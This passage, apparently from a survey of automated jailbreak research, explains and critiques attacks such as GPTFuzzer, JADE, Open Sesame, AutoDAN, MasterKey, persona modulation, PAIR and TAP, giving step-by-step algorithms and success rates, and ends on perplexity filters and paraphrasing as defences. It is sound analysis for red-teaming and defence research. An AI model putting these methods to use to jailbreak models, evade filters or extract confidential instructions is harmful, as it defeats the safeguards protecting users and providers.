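Before fuzzing, Yu and colleagues measured how well the human-written templates worked. On both ChatGPT and Vicuna-7B, the best template succeeded on 99 of 100 questions. But ChatGPT had become harder to jailbreak. On average, 52 of the 77 templates worked per question on the March 2023 version, but only 22 did on the June version. Llama-2-7B-Chat was much more resistant. The best template worked on 20 of the questions, 47 templates never worked, and no template worked on 46 of the questions.

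Llama-2 was therefore the real test, and Yu and colleagues ran two experiments on it. In the first, they tried each of the 46 resistant questions separately, with up to 500 queries per question, and stopped at the first success. In the second, they tried every new template on all 100 questions, up to a total of 50,000 queries, enough for 500 templates. They repeated both experiments with different sets of starting templates.

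| Starting templates | Resistant questions jailbroken | Average queries | Top-1 rate, 100 questions | Top-5 rate, 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human templates, no fuzzing | 0 of 46 | – | 20% | 47% |
| All 77 | 43 of 46 | 178 | 60% | 87% |
| The 30 that had worked at least once | 45 of 46 | 106 | 47% | 90% |
| The best five | 46 of 46 | 22 | 57% | 96% |
| The 47 that had never worked | 21 of 46 | 359 | 53% | 93% |

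Starting from all 77 templates, the fuzzer tripled the top-1 rate and nearly doubled the top-5 rate. Part of the increase comes from selection. The best of 500 new templates will tend to beat the best of 77 old ones even if the two sets are equally good on average, and Yu and colleagues chose the best templates with the same questions they used to measure the reported rates.

The choice of starting templates mattered a lot in the first experiment and very little in the second. Yu and colleagues suggest that the larger query budget made up for poor starting templates. But both experiments allowed 500 new templates per run, so the budget can't fully explain the difference.

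The way the algorithm works may offer a better explanation. A template enters the pool only after a success, and in the first experiment the first success ends the search. The pool therefore never grows and no seed ever receives a reward, so the fuzzer cycles through the human-written templates, rewriting the original each time. Every jailbreak it finds is a single rewrite of a human-written template, so the quality of those templates determines the outcome. In the second experiment, a template that works on even one of the 100 questions is added to the pool, and the fuzzer can build on it.

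### The claim of over 90%

Yu and colleagues state in their abstract that GPTFuzzer achieves success rates above 90% against ChatGPT and Llama-2, even from poor starting templates. On Llama-2 this is a top-5 rate, which counts a question as a success if any of the five best templates works. The best single template generated from the poor seeds worked on 53% of the questions, and with all 77 seeds the top-5 rate was only 87%. Yu and colleagues repeat the claim on the project's web page without mentioning the five attempts per question.

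A human-written template had already reached 99% on ChatGPT, so 90% is not an achievement in itself. In a more informative side experiment, Yu and colleagues gave the fuzzer only the three human-written templates that had never worked on ChatGPT, and it produced one that worked on all 100 questions. On Vicuna, where only one template had never worked, the same test gave a top-1 rate of around 40%.

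A more serious concern is that the same judge both guides the search and scores the results, so its mistakes can be reported as successes. At the measured error rate of 2.7%, the judge would mistake one refusal in 37 for a jailbreak. The search from the best five seeds needed only 22 queries on average, so these mistakes alone could have ended many of those searches.

However, other results indicate that the judge's error rate on Llama-2 was much lower, evidently because the model's plain refusals were easy to recognise. When the fuzzer started from the 47 templates that had never worked, it failed on 25 questions, so the judge must have labelled 500 responses in a row as refusals for each question. If the judge had made independent errors at a rate of 2.7%, the chance of that happening for a single question would be about one in a million.

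The judge is more likely to misclassify partial refusals, because in them the model adopts the tone of a villain or a hacker without saying anything forbidden. A search that rewards these mistakes could collect templates that produce partial refusals. Yu and colleagues mention finding some misclassified responses, but they don't report how many of the final successes a person would have accepted.

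### Transfer to other models

Yu and colleagues fuzzed ChatGPT, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B together to produce templates that transfer to other models, keeping a template only if it worked at least once on each of the three. They then tested the best five on 100 new questions, so the templates were not tested on the questions used to choose them. The top-5 rate was 100% on ChatGPT, at least 90% on Claude 2 and PaLM-2, about 80% on the largest Llama-2, and just over 60% on GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

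GPTFuzzer did far better on Claude 2 than Zou and colleagues' suffixes, which had worked on only 2.1% of requests. The two tests used different questions and judges, and some of GPTFuzzer's questions are mild (one asks how to make someone step in poo). Still, the gap is wide enough that the readable templates probably exploited a weakness that the suffixes did not. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, unmodified human-written templates also did better than GCG on the commercial models.

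The comparison included MasterKey, another attack from 2023 that has a language model rewrite templates. Five rewrites of the best human-written template, made without feedback, did about as well as the human-written templates. Yu and colleagues conclude that rewriting alone isn't enough. They may be right, but GPTFuzzer also had many more chances, because its five templates were the best of more than 260 it had tried.

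### LLM-Fuzzer, the 2024 version

Yu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Fuzzer*, presented the same design at a security conference with better experiments. They selected 100 questions on which all 77 human-written templates had failed, both on Llama-2-7B-Chat and on a newer version of GPT-3.5, so the starting success rate was zero. They ran each experiment five times and reported the spread.

The fuzzer jailbroke GPT-3.5 on about 97 of the 100 questions and Llama-2 on 90 when it took one question at a time, with a limit of 500 queries. It needed an average of 225 queries on GPT-3.5 and 345 on Llama-2, and cost around five or six cents per question. When it targeted all 100 questions at once, its best template succeeded on 89.2% of them on GPT-3.5 and 57.8% on Llama-2. Using the five best templates raised these rates to 93.1% and 85.0%.

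These results fix the weakest part of the 2023 paper, since on GPT-3.5 the fuzzer now succeeded where every human-written template had failed. The average top-5 rate on Llama-2 was below 90%. Transfer remained strong on most models, including the two larger versions of Llama-2, but was poorest on Google's Gemini 1.0, which was then very recent. Yu and colleagues suggest that Google had tested it more thoroughly against such attacks.

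Both papers include ablations, which remove or replace one component at a time to see how much it contributes. The table shows how different ways of choosing seeds affect attacks on Llama-2.

| Seed selection | 2023, top-1 / top-5 | 2024, top-1 / top-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 37% / 55% | 34% / 56% |
| Each seed in turn | 29% / 59% | 29% / 57% |
| UCB | 55% / 81% | 54% / 82% |
| Ordinary tree search | not tested | 50% / 78% |
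| MCTS-Explore | 60% / 87% | 58% / 85% |

Choosing seeds by past success raised the top-1 rate by about 20 percentage points over random choice. The evidence that the tree helps is much weaker. Ordinary tree search did slightly worse than UCB, which has no tree. MCTS-Explore beat UCB by about 4 points in 2024, but its own results had a standard deviation of 3 between runs. Changing α, β and p within reasonable ranges made little difference.

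Yu and colleagues tested the mutation operators by using one at a time in their 2023 paper and removing one at a time in their 2024 paper. In the first test, Crossover did best, with a top-1 rate of 47%, while Shorten reached only 23%, barely above the 20% of the human-written templates. In the second, removing Expand caused the largest loss, 6 points, and removing Shorten or Rephrase caused a loss of only 2 or 3. A fuzzer of this kind evidently benefits from several operators but can do without any particular one.

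### What GPTFuzzer kept from AFL

GPTFuzzer follows AFL's loop closely, but nearly every component inside the loop is different.

| Component | AFL | GPTFuzzer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main loop | Choose, mutate, run, keep or discard | The same | Kept |
| Starting inputs | Sample files | Human-written templates | Kept |
| Choice of seed | Cycles through a queue | Tree search guided by past success | Replaced |
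| Mutation | Flips bits, copies and splices blocks | A language model rewrites the text | Replaced |
| Oracle | Crash or time limit | A classifier trained on labelled responses | Replaced |
| Reason to keep an input | It reaches new code | It produces a jailbreak | Replaced |
| Code coverage | Counts transitions between branch points | None | Dropped |
| Trimming | Shortens a seed while its behaviour stays the same | None (Shorten makes no such check) | Dropped |

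The change of mutation operators can also make it harder to search near a promising input. AFL's mutations are often as small as one flipped bit, so the program usually takes a path close to the one it took on the original input (Zhao et al., 2022). The fuzzer can therefore explore similar inputs in small steps. A language model that replaces a template's whole scenario may produce a template that has little in common with the original.

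The loss of coverage matters most. AFL would keep the malformed date from the earlier example, which exposes no fault itself but leads to the crash two steps later. GPTFuzzer keeps only templates that have already succeeded. If the target refuses everything, the fuzzer has no way to rank the refusals by how close they came to compliance. Testing each template on 100 questions partly makes up for this, because the fuzzer can build on a template that succeeds on only a few.

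AFL saves crashing inputs for the developer and builds new inputs from those that reached new code. GPTFuzzer instead builds on the jailbreaks it has found, so it tends to produce variations on what already works. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that its templates often share expressions and structures, and that it has difficulty finding new patterns of attack.

In the conference paper, Yu and colleagues state that their fuzzer has neither coverage nor crashes to guide it. Yu's slides for the *LLM-Fuzzer* talk (2024) list a coverage-guided version as future work. It isn't obvious what such a version should measure, since neuron coverage was a poor predictor of faults in image classifiers.

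### JADE: making the question more complex

GPTFuzzer inserts the question into the template unchanged, so a filter for suspicious keywords could still catch the prompt. *JADE* (Zhang, Pan and Yang, 2023) instead takes a harmful question that a model would normally refuse and makes its sentence structure more complex until the model answers. The method draws on Noam Chomsky's theory of grammar, in which a limited set of rules can generate an unlimited number of sentences.

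JADE first builds a parse tree, a diagram that divides a sentence into phrases and the phrases into words. It then applies generative rules, which add phrases to the tree, and transformational rules, which rearrange the tree while preserving the core meaning. Generative rules might expand "Who killed the colonel?" into "Who killed the retired colonel in the library on the night of the storm?" A transformational rule could then turn this into "By whom was the retired colonel killed in the library on the night of the storm?" After each change, JADE queries the model again and has a judge assess the response.

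Zhang and colleagues argue that safety training can cover only a small sample of the ways to phrase a request, so a model may fail to recognise the same intention in an unfamiliar sentence structure. This is plausible, and it would explain why an attack without any fictional scenario can work. But each new version also gives the attacker another attempt, and some would probably succeed even if complexity had no effect. A fair test would compare JADE's questions with the same number of simple rewordings.

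The paper tests JADE on 18 models: eight open Chinese models, six commercial Chinese models and four commercial English ones. JADE's questions drew unsafe responses about 70% of the time on average, according to the majority vote of human labellers. The paper gives the rate for the original questions as 10% in one place and 20% in another. The increase is large with either figure, and it doesn't depend on the judge that guided the search, because people labelled the responses.

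The 70% measures how well successful questions transfer to other models, rather than attack success in the usual sense, because Zhang and colleagues selected the test questions from those that had already broken at least one model. The share of harmful questions that JADE can turn into successful ones may be much lower.

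## Evolutionary search and language models as attackers, July to December 2023

GCG needs the target's weights, and a perplexity filter can catch its gibberish suffixes. Between July and December 2023, several groups tried to overcome one or both of these limitations. Some used evolutionary search. Others used a second language model to write the attacks. In the most influential version, that model writes a prompt and repeatedly revises it based on the target's responses.

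### Open Sesame: evolution from text alone

In *Open Sesame! Universal Black-Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models*, Lapid, Langberg and Sipper (2023) kept GCG's aim of finding one suffix for every request but assumed that the attacker sees only the text of the responses. They used a genetic algorithm, as Alzantot and colleagues had done in 2018 to replace words with synonyms. The earlier algorithm could rank its candidates by the probability that the classifier gave each label. A chat model that returns only text provides no such number, and most early candidates get nearly the same refusal, so they are hard to rank.

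Lapid and colleagues therefore computed a number from the meaning of the response. They chose a target opening in which the model agrees to help, as GCG does. They then passed the target and the actual response through a text embedder, a separate network that turns a whole text into a list of numbers and gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. If u is the list for the response and v the list for the target,

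fitness = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

This is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Real lists have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. If the target is at (3, 4), a response at (4, 3) scores 24/25, or 0.96, and a response at (4, −3) scores 0. The algorithm can therefore rank one failed suffix above another. It runs as follows:

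1. Make 10, 20 or 30 suffixes, each consisting of 20, 40 or 60 random tokens.
2. Append each suffix to 50 requests drawn at random, query the model, and average the 50 similarities.
3. Copy the fittest fifth of the suffixes unchanged into the next generation.
4. Fill the other places with children. To choose a parent, draw two suffixes at random and take the fitter one. Cut two parents at a random point and exchange the ends.
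5. Replace some of the children's tokens with random ones and return to step 2, for 100 generations.

Lapid and colleagues evolved suffixes on 70% of AdvBench's harmful requests and tested them on the other 30%. The smallest search used 50,000 queries (10 suffixes tried on 50 requests in each of 100 generations) and the largest used 150,000. With the best of three embedders, the average success rate was 95.5% on Vicuna-7B and 98.7% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 0.6% and 16.3% without a suffix.

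These figures are hard to trust. In most other tests from 2023, Llama-2 was much harder to jailbreak than Vicuna, but here it was slightly easier, and it was counted as jailbroken on one request in six with no attack at all. The likely cause is that Lapid and colleagues told both models to open with one stock phrase if they knew the answer and with another if they didn't. Their judge counted a success if the response began with the first phrase and contained no stock refusal. The suffix therefore only had to make the model switch from the second phrase to the first, which is probably much easier than getting it to answer the request. In one of the successes they print, the response opens with the first phrase and then gives ordinary advice on agricultural pests, which the request wasn't about. A search with 10 suffixes also did as well as one with 30.

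The method did not need the model's weights, but its prompts were still gibberish. *All in How You Ask for It* (2024) describes it as a black-box version of GCG and says a provider could easily block its unreadable prompts. Lapid and colleagues acknowledge that a perplexity check might detect them. Researchers still evolve suffixes this way, for example in *GAS-Leak-LLM* (2026).

### Two attacks named AutoDAN

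In October 2023, two groups separately published attacks named AutoDAN, after "Do Anything Now", a well-known family of handwritten jailbreaks. Both attacks produce readable text, but Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) evolve an existing jailbreak, while Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) build a new text from scratch.

| | Liu and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A handwritten jailbreak | An empty text |
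| Search | Genetic algorithm over sentences and words | Gradient search, one token at a time |
| Access needed | Probability of a chosen response | Weights and gradients |
| What keeps the text readable | Rewording by GPT-4, and synonyms | A score that rewards natural continuations |

Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 reword one handwritten prompt many times to make a population. A prompt's fitness is the negative of GCG's loss, so it is high if the prompt makes the model likely to begin its reply affirmatively. Computing fitness requires no gradients, but it requires the probability the model assigns to a text the attacker chooses. A chat service that returns only text doesn't supply this probability, so Liu and colleagues searched on open models.

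The search alternates between words and sentences. In the word stage, the program takes the average fitness of the prompts that contain a word, then averages that with the word's score from the previous round to reduce the effect of chance. Suppose "librarian" scored −2.0 last time and now appears in two prompts with fitness −1.0 and −1.4. Those prompts average −1.2, so the word's new score is the mean of −2.0 and −1.2, or −1.6. Words with high scores then tend to replace their near-synonyms in other prompts.

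A sentence stage follows every five word stages. The best tenth of the prompts survive unchanged. The program draws parents for the rest with probability proportional to exp(fitness), so it is about 7.4 times as likely to pick a prompt with fitness −1 as one with fitness −3. A parent has a 50% chance of exchanging sentences with another at up to five points, and the program sends each child back to GPT-4 for rewording with 1% probability. The search ends when the model's response contains no stock refusal phrase, or after 100 rounds.

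Liu and colleagues ran this separately for each of 520 AdvBench requests. The table shows success rates with GPT-4 as judge.

| Attack | Vicuna-7B | Guanaco-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Perplexity of the Llama-2 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten prompt | 33.9% | 35.4% | 3.5% | 23 |
| GCG | 87.5% | 97.5% | 43.1% | 1,028 |
| AutoDAN, sentences only | 95.0% | 94.6% | 58.5% | 40 |
| AutoDAN, sentences and words | 91.7% | 93.7% | 65.6% | 54 |

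The prompts stayed almost as readable as the handwritten original, and a perplexity filter that reduced GCG's success on Llama-2 to zero did not affect them. The word stage, which Liu and colleagues present as the main refinement, helped only on Llama-2. In an ablation on that model, a plain genetic algorithm with a simpler starting prompt succeeded 28% of the time. Starting from the famous jailbreak added 14 percentage points, using GPT-4 for the rewording added 16, and the word stage added 7. A search took about 12 minutes per request on one graphics processor, compared with 15 for GCG.

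GPT-4 somewhat overcounted jailbreaks when used as a judge. Five people labelled 50 responses from a GCG attack on Llama-2, and their majority vote classed 7 as jailbreaks. GPT-4 classed 12 as jailbreaks and matched the majority label on 45 of the 50 responses, so all five of its errors were false positives. Checking for refusal phrases also gave a total of 7, but matched the majority label on only 38 responses.

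Prompts evolved on Llama-2 transferred well to the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, where they succeeded 65.8% of the time, as measured by phrase matching. The success rate on GPT-4 was 0.8%.

### Building a readable attack token by token

Zhu and colleagues write text from left to right, as a language model does, but they score each candidate token x for two things:

score(x) = w × log p(target opening | request, text so far, x) + log p(x | request, text so far)

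The first term measures how much the token helps the attack, and the second how naturally it continues the text. The weight w is 100. As in AutoPrompt and GCG, the gradient supplies a shortlist, here of 512 tokens. GCG's shortlist ignores readability and usually contains no readable tokens, so Zhu and colleagues use the second term in making the shortlist too. The program then computes exact scores for the shortlist and draws a token at random, favouring high scores. It repeats this step at the same position until the search settles, then moves to the next position. A run has 500 such steps and computes as many exact scores as a run of GCG.

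Because the two terms are added, the attack has more influence over the next token when several continuations are about equally likely. Many nouns could naturally follow "set in a". If "library" has a log-probability of −3.0 and "castle" one of −3.4, an advantage of 2 points on the attack term is enough for "castle" to score higher. After the fragment "lib", however, "rary" may have a log-probability of −0.01 and "table" one of −14. The same 2-point advantage for "table" is then too small to prevent "rary" from completing the word.

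Zhu and colleagues optimised each text on 25 AdvBench requests and tested it on 25 others. They counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of a list of refusal phrases, and they averaged five runs. On Vicuna-7B, AutoDAN succeeded on 88.0% of the new requests and GCG on 96.4%. They then added a filter that blocks any suffix with a perplexity above 884, a threshold that would also block a tenth of ordinary users' prompts. GCG's success rate fell to zero, while AutoDAN's didn't change. AutoDAN's texts had an average perplexity of 12, below the median of 126 for ordinary prompts. The results were similar on Guanaco-7B. The results on Pythia-12B, the third target, mean little because that model complied with 84% of the requests without any attack.

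Readable text also generalised better from little data. Text that Zhu and colleagues optimised on a single request worked on 77.6% of 25 others, compared with 44.0% for GCG. Text optimised only on Vicuna-7B succeeded 66.1% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 29.4% on GPT-4, compared with 16.7% and zero for GCG. Zhu and colleagues checked the phrase list against 600 responses they had labelled by hand and found that it inflated such figures by 9% to 15%, too little to account for the gap.

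The two AutoDANs had different success rates on GPT-4, 29.4% and 0.8%, possibly because of their starting points. The one with the lower rate started from a famous jailbreak, which OpenAI had good reason to train its models against, while the other used newly generated text that OpenAI could not have seen. However, the two tests also used different source models and requests, and possibly different versions of GPT-4.

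Much of the search's output resembles handwritten jailbreaks, with the request moved into a fictional setting or surrounded by detailed demands about format, even though the search had no examples of jailbreaks and no reward for imitating them. This suggests that such devices exploit regularities in how models are trained, which a search can find on its own. With a different target text, the same program got Vicuna-7B to reveal confidential instructions in 95.6% of tests, compared with 2.0% for a plain request.

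Zhu and colleagues concede that Llama-2 was still a challenge for their method, although other readable attacks could jailbreak it with high success.

### Training a model to write jailbreaks

The attacks described so far use a language model as an assistant at most. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *MasterKey*, trained one to generate the attacks itself. Perez and colleagues had used reinforcement learning to train a question writer the year before, but its questions were mostly ordinary, whereas MasterKey's model rewrites jailbreak templates. Its designers treated this rewriting as style transfer, a standard problem in language processing that involves rewording a text while keeping its meaning.

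The researchers collected 85 jailbreak templates from a website and earlier research, and had ChatGPT produce variants. They then trained Vicuna-13B in three stages. The model first learned to continue jailbreak templates, then to turn an original into a variant. In the last stage, they tried its variants on several chatbots, scored each variant by its number of successful jailbreaks, and trained the model on high- and low-scoring variants. They also inferred from response times that some chatbots had hidden filters, and took these into account.

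For the test, the trained model wrote ten variants of each of the 85 templates. Deng and colleagues combined each of the 850 variants with 20 prohibited questions and sent the resulting prompts to four chatbots, for a total of 68,000 queries. They counted any attempt at a prohibited answer as a success, even if the answer was inaccurate. In their study of the existing templates, they checked this by hand. The rates below are averages over four categories of question.

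| Source of templates | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Bard | Bing Chat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing templates | 21.1% | 7.2% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 7.33% |
| Rewritten by ordinary Vicuna | 2.7% | 2.2% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| Rewritten by GPT-4 | 32.7% | 9.8% | 2.1% | 1.5% | 11.5% |
| Rewritten by MasterKey | 43.7% | 14.5% | 14.5% | 13.6% | 21.58% |

The training clearly worked, since Vicuna without it made the templates worse, sometimes returning only the placeholder for the question. GPT-3.5 raises the overall average to 21.58%; the rate on each of the other three chatbots is about 14%. The overall average can't be compared with GPTFuzzer's rates, because it includes every template, while GPTFuzzer reports only its best.

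The rise on Bard and Bing Chat, from under 1% to about 14%, is more striking. It may be partly due to a template that Deng and colleagues wrote by hand to get around the filters and used as a seed for others. If so, the trained model accounts for only part of the rise.

Persona modulation is a simpler scheme that needs no training. The attacker instructs a model to play a character who would be willing to answer. In *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 invent the characters and write the instructions. They tested one question in each of 43 prohibited categories. For each question, GPT-4 proposed five characters and wrote three prompts per character. The researchers sampled three responses to each prompt, for a total of 1,935 from each target model. GPT-4 also judged the responses,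 and classified 42.5% of GPT-4's as harmful, 61.0% of Claude 2's and 35.9% of Vicuna-33B's. Without a persona, the rates were 1.4% or lower.

The judge missed about a third of the harmful responses in a hand-labelled sample, so the true rates were probably higher. However, the comparison with the baseline overstates the attack's effect. At least some of the questions are innocuous, such as one about how to spread one's perspective widely. A model with no persona can answer such a question helpfully and harmlessly, so a low baseline doesn't show that it would have refused. Shah and colleagues point out that the result for Claude 2 still supports Zou and colleagues' suspicion that the model had only seemed robust to their suffixes.

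GPT-4 writes these prompts without ever seeing how the target responds. The next two attacks add that feedback.

### PAIR: an attacker that reads the refusals

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), an attack inspired by social engineering, or talking people into breaking rules. An attacker model writes prompts, a target model responds, and a judge model decides whether each response is a jailbreak. After each failure, the attacker receives its prompt, the response and the verdict, then writes a short assessment of what went wrong, followed by a new prompt. The target receives each prompt in a new conversation, with no record of earlier attempts.

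In a hypothetical example, a target model has been trained never to write the word "banana", and an attacker tries to make it do so. The attacker first asks for the word directly. The target declines, and the judge reports a failure. The attacker notes that naming the word gave the goal away, and asks which yellow fruit people peel before eating. The target replies that it knows the fruit but can't name it, and the judge reports another failure. The attacker then notes that the target recognises any question whose whole answer is the forbidden word, so it asks for the ingredients of a classic ice-cream sundae served in a long dish. The target lists a banana along with the cherries. The judge finds the word, and the search ends after three queries.

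A conversation like this can get stuck, so PAIR runs N of them at once (the paper calls them streams), each with at most K attempts, for a maximum of N × K queries. Chao and colleagues set N to 30 and K to 3, for a limit of 90. They spread three strategies across the conversations: role play, appeals to logic and appeals to authority.

They tested PAIR on 100 requests from the benchmark JailbreakBench, with the open model Mixtral as attacker and Llama Guard as judge. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures, assuming that every failed search used all 90 queries.

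| Target | Success rate | Queries per successful search | Queries per jailbreak, counting failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 88% | 10.0 | 22 |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 | 57 |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 33.0 | 119 |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 | 121 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 4% | 56.0 | about 2,200 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | 13.7 | about 2,900 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | – | – |

The "twenty queries" figure in the title therefore applies to a successful search on an easy target. Still, PAIR needed far fewer model runs than GCG, which used about 256,000 per request. Jailbreaking Vicuna with PAIR took 34 seconds on average and cost less than three cents.

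Whether PAIR or GCG is stronger depends on the test. On the JailbreakBench requests, PAIR succeeded more often than GCG against Vicuna (88% to 56%), and both did badly against Llama-2 (4% for PAIR, 2% for GCG). On 50 requests from AdvBench, with Vicuna as PAIR's attacker, the two were about equal against Vicuna, but GCG succeeded on 54% of requests to Llama-2 and PAIR on 10%. The same paper therefore reports success rates of 2% and 54% for GCG against Llama-2. Inconsistencies like this were one reason for creating common benchmarks such as HarmBench, which appeared in 2024.

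To choose a judge for PAIR, Chao and colleagues compared six automatic judges with the majority vote of three experts on 100 responses. GPT-4 agreed with the experts most often, at 88%, but it classed 16% of the harmless responses as jailbreaks. Llama Guard agreed only 76% of the time and missed 47% of the jailbreaks, but its false alarm rate was 7%. The researchers chose Llama Guard because they preferred to understate success, so PAIR's reported rates are probably too low. A low false alarm rate also suits a search, because a false alarm ends the search while a missed jailbreak only adds queries.

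The ablations give reason to doubt that PAIR's iterative refinement contributes much. Most jailbreaks came on the first or second attempt in a conversation, longer conversations brought diminishing returns, and beyond 50 attempts the attacker began to repeat itself. Run as 30 conversations of three attempts each, PAIR largely samples many different openings. When Chao and colleagues removed the attacker's written assessments, success on Vicuna fell from 93% to 87%. But the default version scored 93% in that experiment and 88% in the main one, so a 6-point difference may be noise. Removing the example prompts from the attacker's instructions lowered the rate more, to 76%. Role play alone produced 82 of the 88 jailbreaks of Vicuna.

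Larger attacker models weren't always more effective. Against Vicuna, Mixtral's attacks succeeded on 88% of requests, those of the much smaller Vicuna-13B on 78%, and GPT-3.5's on only 69%. Chao and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5's safety training made it less likely to write attacks. It also followed the required output format less reliably.

### TAP: branching and pruning

PAIR's design proved easy to extend, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes it as a general template for red teaming. The first major extension was Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), by Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*. A PAIR conversation is a single chain in which each prompt leads to one successor. TAP lets each prompt have several, and discards the weak ones twice per round:

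1. **Branch.** The attacker writes several variations of every prompt it currently holds.
2. **Prune before querying.** An evaluator, another language model, reads the variations and removes those unlikely to work.
3. **Query and score.** The target responds to the remaining prompts, and the evaluator scores the responses. If one is a jailbreak, the search ends.
4. **Prune after querying.** Otherwise TAP keeps the prompts with the highest scores and returns to step 1.

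Suppose the goal is "banana" again, and the attacker's first four variations are the direct request, the question about a yellow fruit, a request for a fruit salad recipe, and a question about the history of the bicycle. The evaluator removes the bicycle question because it is off topic, and TAP sends the other three to the target. The target refuses the direct request, which scores 1 out of 10. It replies to the fruit question that it can't name the fruit, which scores 4, and it gives a recipe with "one sliced yellow fruit", which scores 6. None of these is a success, so TAP drops the direct request and branches from the other two. One of the new recipe prompts asks for a shopping list with exact names. The target writes "two bananas", and the search ends.

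Mehrotra and colleagues tested TAP on PAIR's 50 AdvBench requests and on a new set of their own. They used GPT-4 to identify successes and checked the responses by hand. On the AdvBench requests, TAP jailbroke GPT-4 90% of the time with an average of 28.8 queries, compared with 60% and 37.7 queries for PAIR. A later revision added the newer GPT-4o. TAP jailbroke it 94% of the time, compared with 78% for the best earlier method, and needed 60% fewer queries. TAP also kept a high success rate, with fewer than 50 queries per request, when Llama Guard screened the target's responses.

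TAP's ablations test branching and pruning separately. On GPT-4 Turbo, TAP succeeded 84% of the time, but only 48% when the attacker model wrote a single variation per round. Without pruning, the success rate stayed within 12% of the full version's, but the search needed nearly twice as many queries. Branching therefore raises the success rate, while pruning mainly reduces the number of queries. These counts cover only queries to the target. TAP also calls the attacker model for every variation and the evaluator for every decision, so the savings are smaller for someone who pays for all three models.

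### Why these loops resemble fuzzing

Most of these attacks resemble fuzzers such as GPTFuzzer. They start with some text, alter it, run the target on it, judge the result and use that judgment to decide what to try next. But their designers mostly got this loop from sources other than fuzzing.

| Attack | What its designers drew on | What guides the search | What carries over to the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
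| Open Sesame | Evolutionary computation, GCG | Similarity of the response to a target text | The fittest suffixes |
| AutoDAN by Liu and colleagues | Genetic algorithms, handwritten jailbreaks, GCG's loss | Probability of a target opening | The fittest prompts |
| AutoDAN by Zhu and colleagues | AutoPrompt, GCG | Gradients, then exact probabilities | The text so far |
| MasterKey | Style transfer, training with rewards | Number of successful jailbreaks | The trained model |
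| Persona modulation | Role-play prompting | Nothing | Nothing |
| PAIR | Social engineering, automatic prompt writing | The response and the judge's verdict | The conversation |
| TAP | PAIR | The evaluator's scores | The highest-scoring prompts |

The resemblance arises because an attacker without gradients can learn about a model only by running it, and so has to generate candidates, test them and build on the promising ones. Chao and colleagues describe PAIR as similar to the iterative version of Automatic Prompt Engineer, a system that uses a language model to write and select instructions for harmless tasks.

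The different origins led to different designs. Fuzzers change their inputs without regard to why the last one failed, and GPTFuzzer's rewriting model never sees the target's response. PAIR's attacker reads the refusal and can revise its prompt accordingly. TAP also has a partial substitute for the code coverage that GPTFuzzer dropped. It keeps failed prompts that its evaluator rates as close to succeeding, so it can approach a jailbreak in steps. The substitute depends on how well the evaluator judges closeness, and it rewards progress towards one goal rather than new behaviour.

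GPTFuzzer's jailbreaks are easier to reuse than those of PAIR and TAP, which stop at the first success and start again for the next request. Mehrotra and colleagues object that GPTFuzzer, unlike TAP, needs successful jailbreaks as seeds, but this overstates the difference. GPTFuzzer also succeeded from seeds that had never worked, and PAIR's attacker receives examples of jailbreaks in its instructions.

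## Early defences and common benchmarks, 2023 to 2024

The first published defences targeted GCG, whose suffixes look unlike anything an ordinary user would type and stop working after small changes. These defences were much less effective against readable prompts. Testing them also showed how loosely researchers had been measuring success, and in 2024 three groups published common benchmarks.

### Filtering out improbable text

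Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tried several simple defences against GCG, starting with a filter that rejects any prompt whose perplexity exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any AdvBench request without a suffix, so all of those requests would pass.

Perplexity averages over all the tokens in a text, so a long prompt can hide a short suffix. If 80 tokens of ordinary text have a perplexity of 30 and a ten-token suffix has a perplexity of 5,000, the whole prompt has a perplexity of only 53. A second version of the filter therefore checks the prompt in windows of ten tokens and rejects it if any window's perplexity is too high.

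Without a filter, GCG succeeded on 79% of requests to Vicuna-7B and 96% of requests to Guanaco-7B. The simple filter let through at most 1% of the attack prompts on each of five open models, and the windowed filter let through none. But averaged over the models, the simple filter also rejected 6% of everyday instructions and the windowed filter rejected 9%. With Vicuna, they rejected 11% and 15% respectively. Jain and colleagues thought it untenable to drop that many harmless prompts, and suggested using the filter to pick out prompts for further checks.

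They also let the attacker know about the filter. The modified attack minimises

(1 − α) × GCG's loss + α × log-perplexity of the suffix

With α = 0.1, 20-token suffixes succeeded 32% of the time and passed the windowed filter 17% of the time. For 10-token suffixes, the rates were 52% and 32%. A suffix must do both to work against a filtered model, so fewer than a third of the attacks could have worked at either length. Larger values of α made the attack ineffective. Jain and colleagues concluded that the search methods of the time were too weak to satisfy both terms of the objective.

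Zhu and colleagues' AutoDAN overturned that conclusion about a month later by achieving both aims. PAIR, TAP and the other method named AutoDAN also produce readable prompts. *Jailbreaking Large Language Models Through Alignment Vulnerabilities in Out-of-Distribution Settings* (2024) found that the perplexities of its own readable attack prompts overlapped with those of harmless queries. A perplexity filter strict enough to stop such attacks would therefore also block some harmless queries.

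### Rewording the prompt

Jain and colleagues also had ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt before the target model received it. A paraphrase should preserve the meaning of an ordinary request but drop a string of random-looking tokens, because the string has no meaning.

| Model | GCG, no defence | GCG, prompt paraphrased | Plain request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
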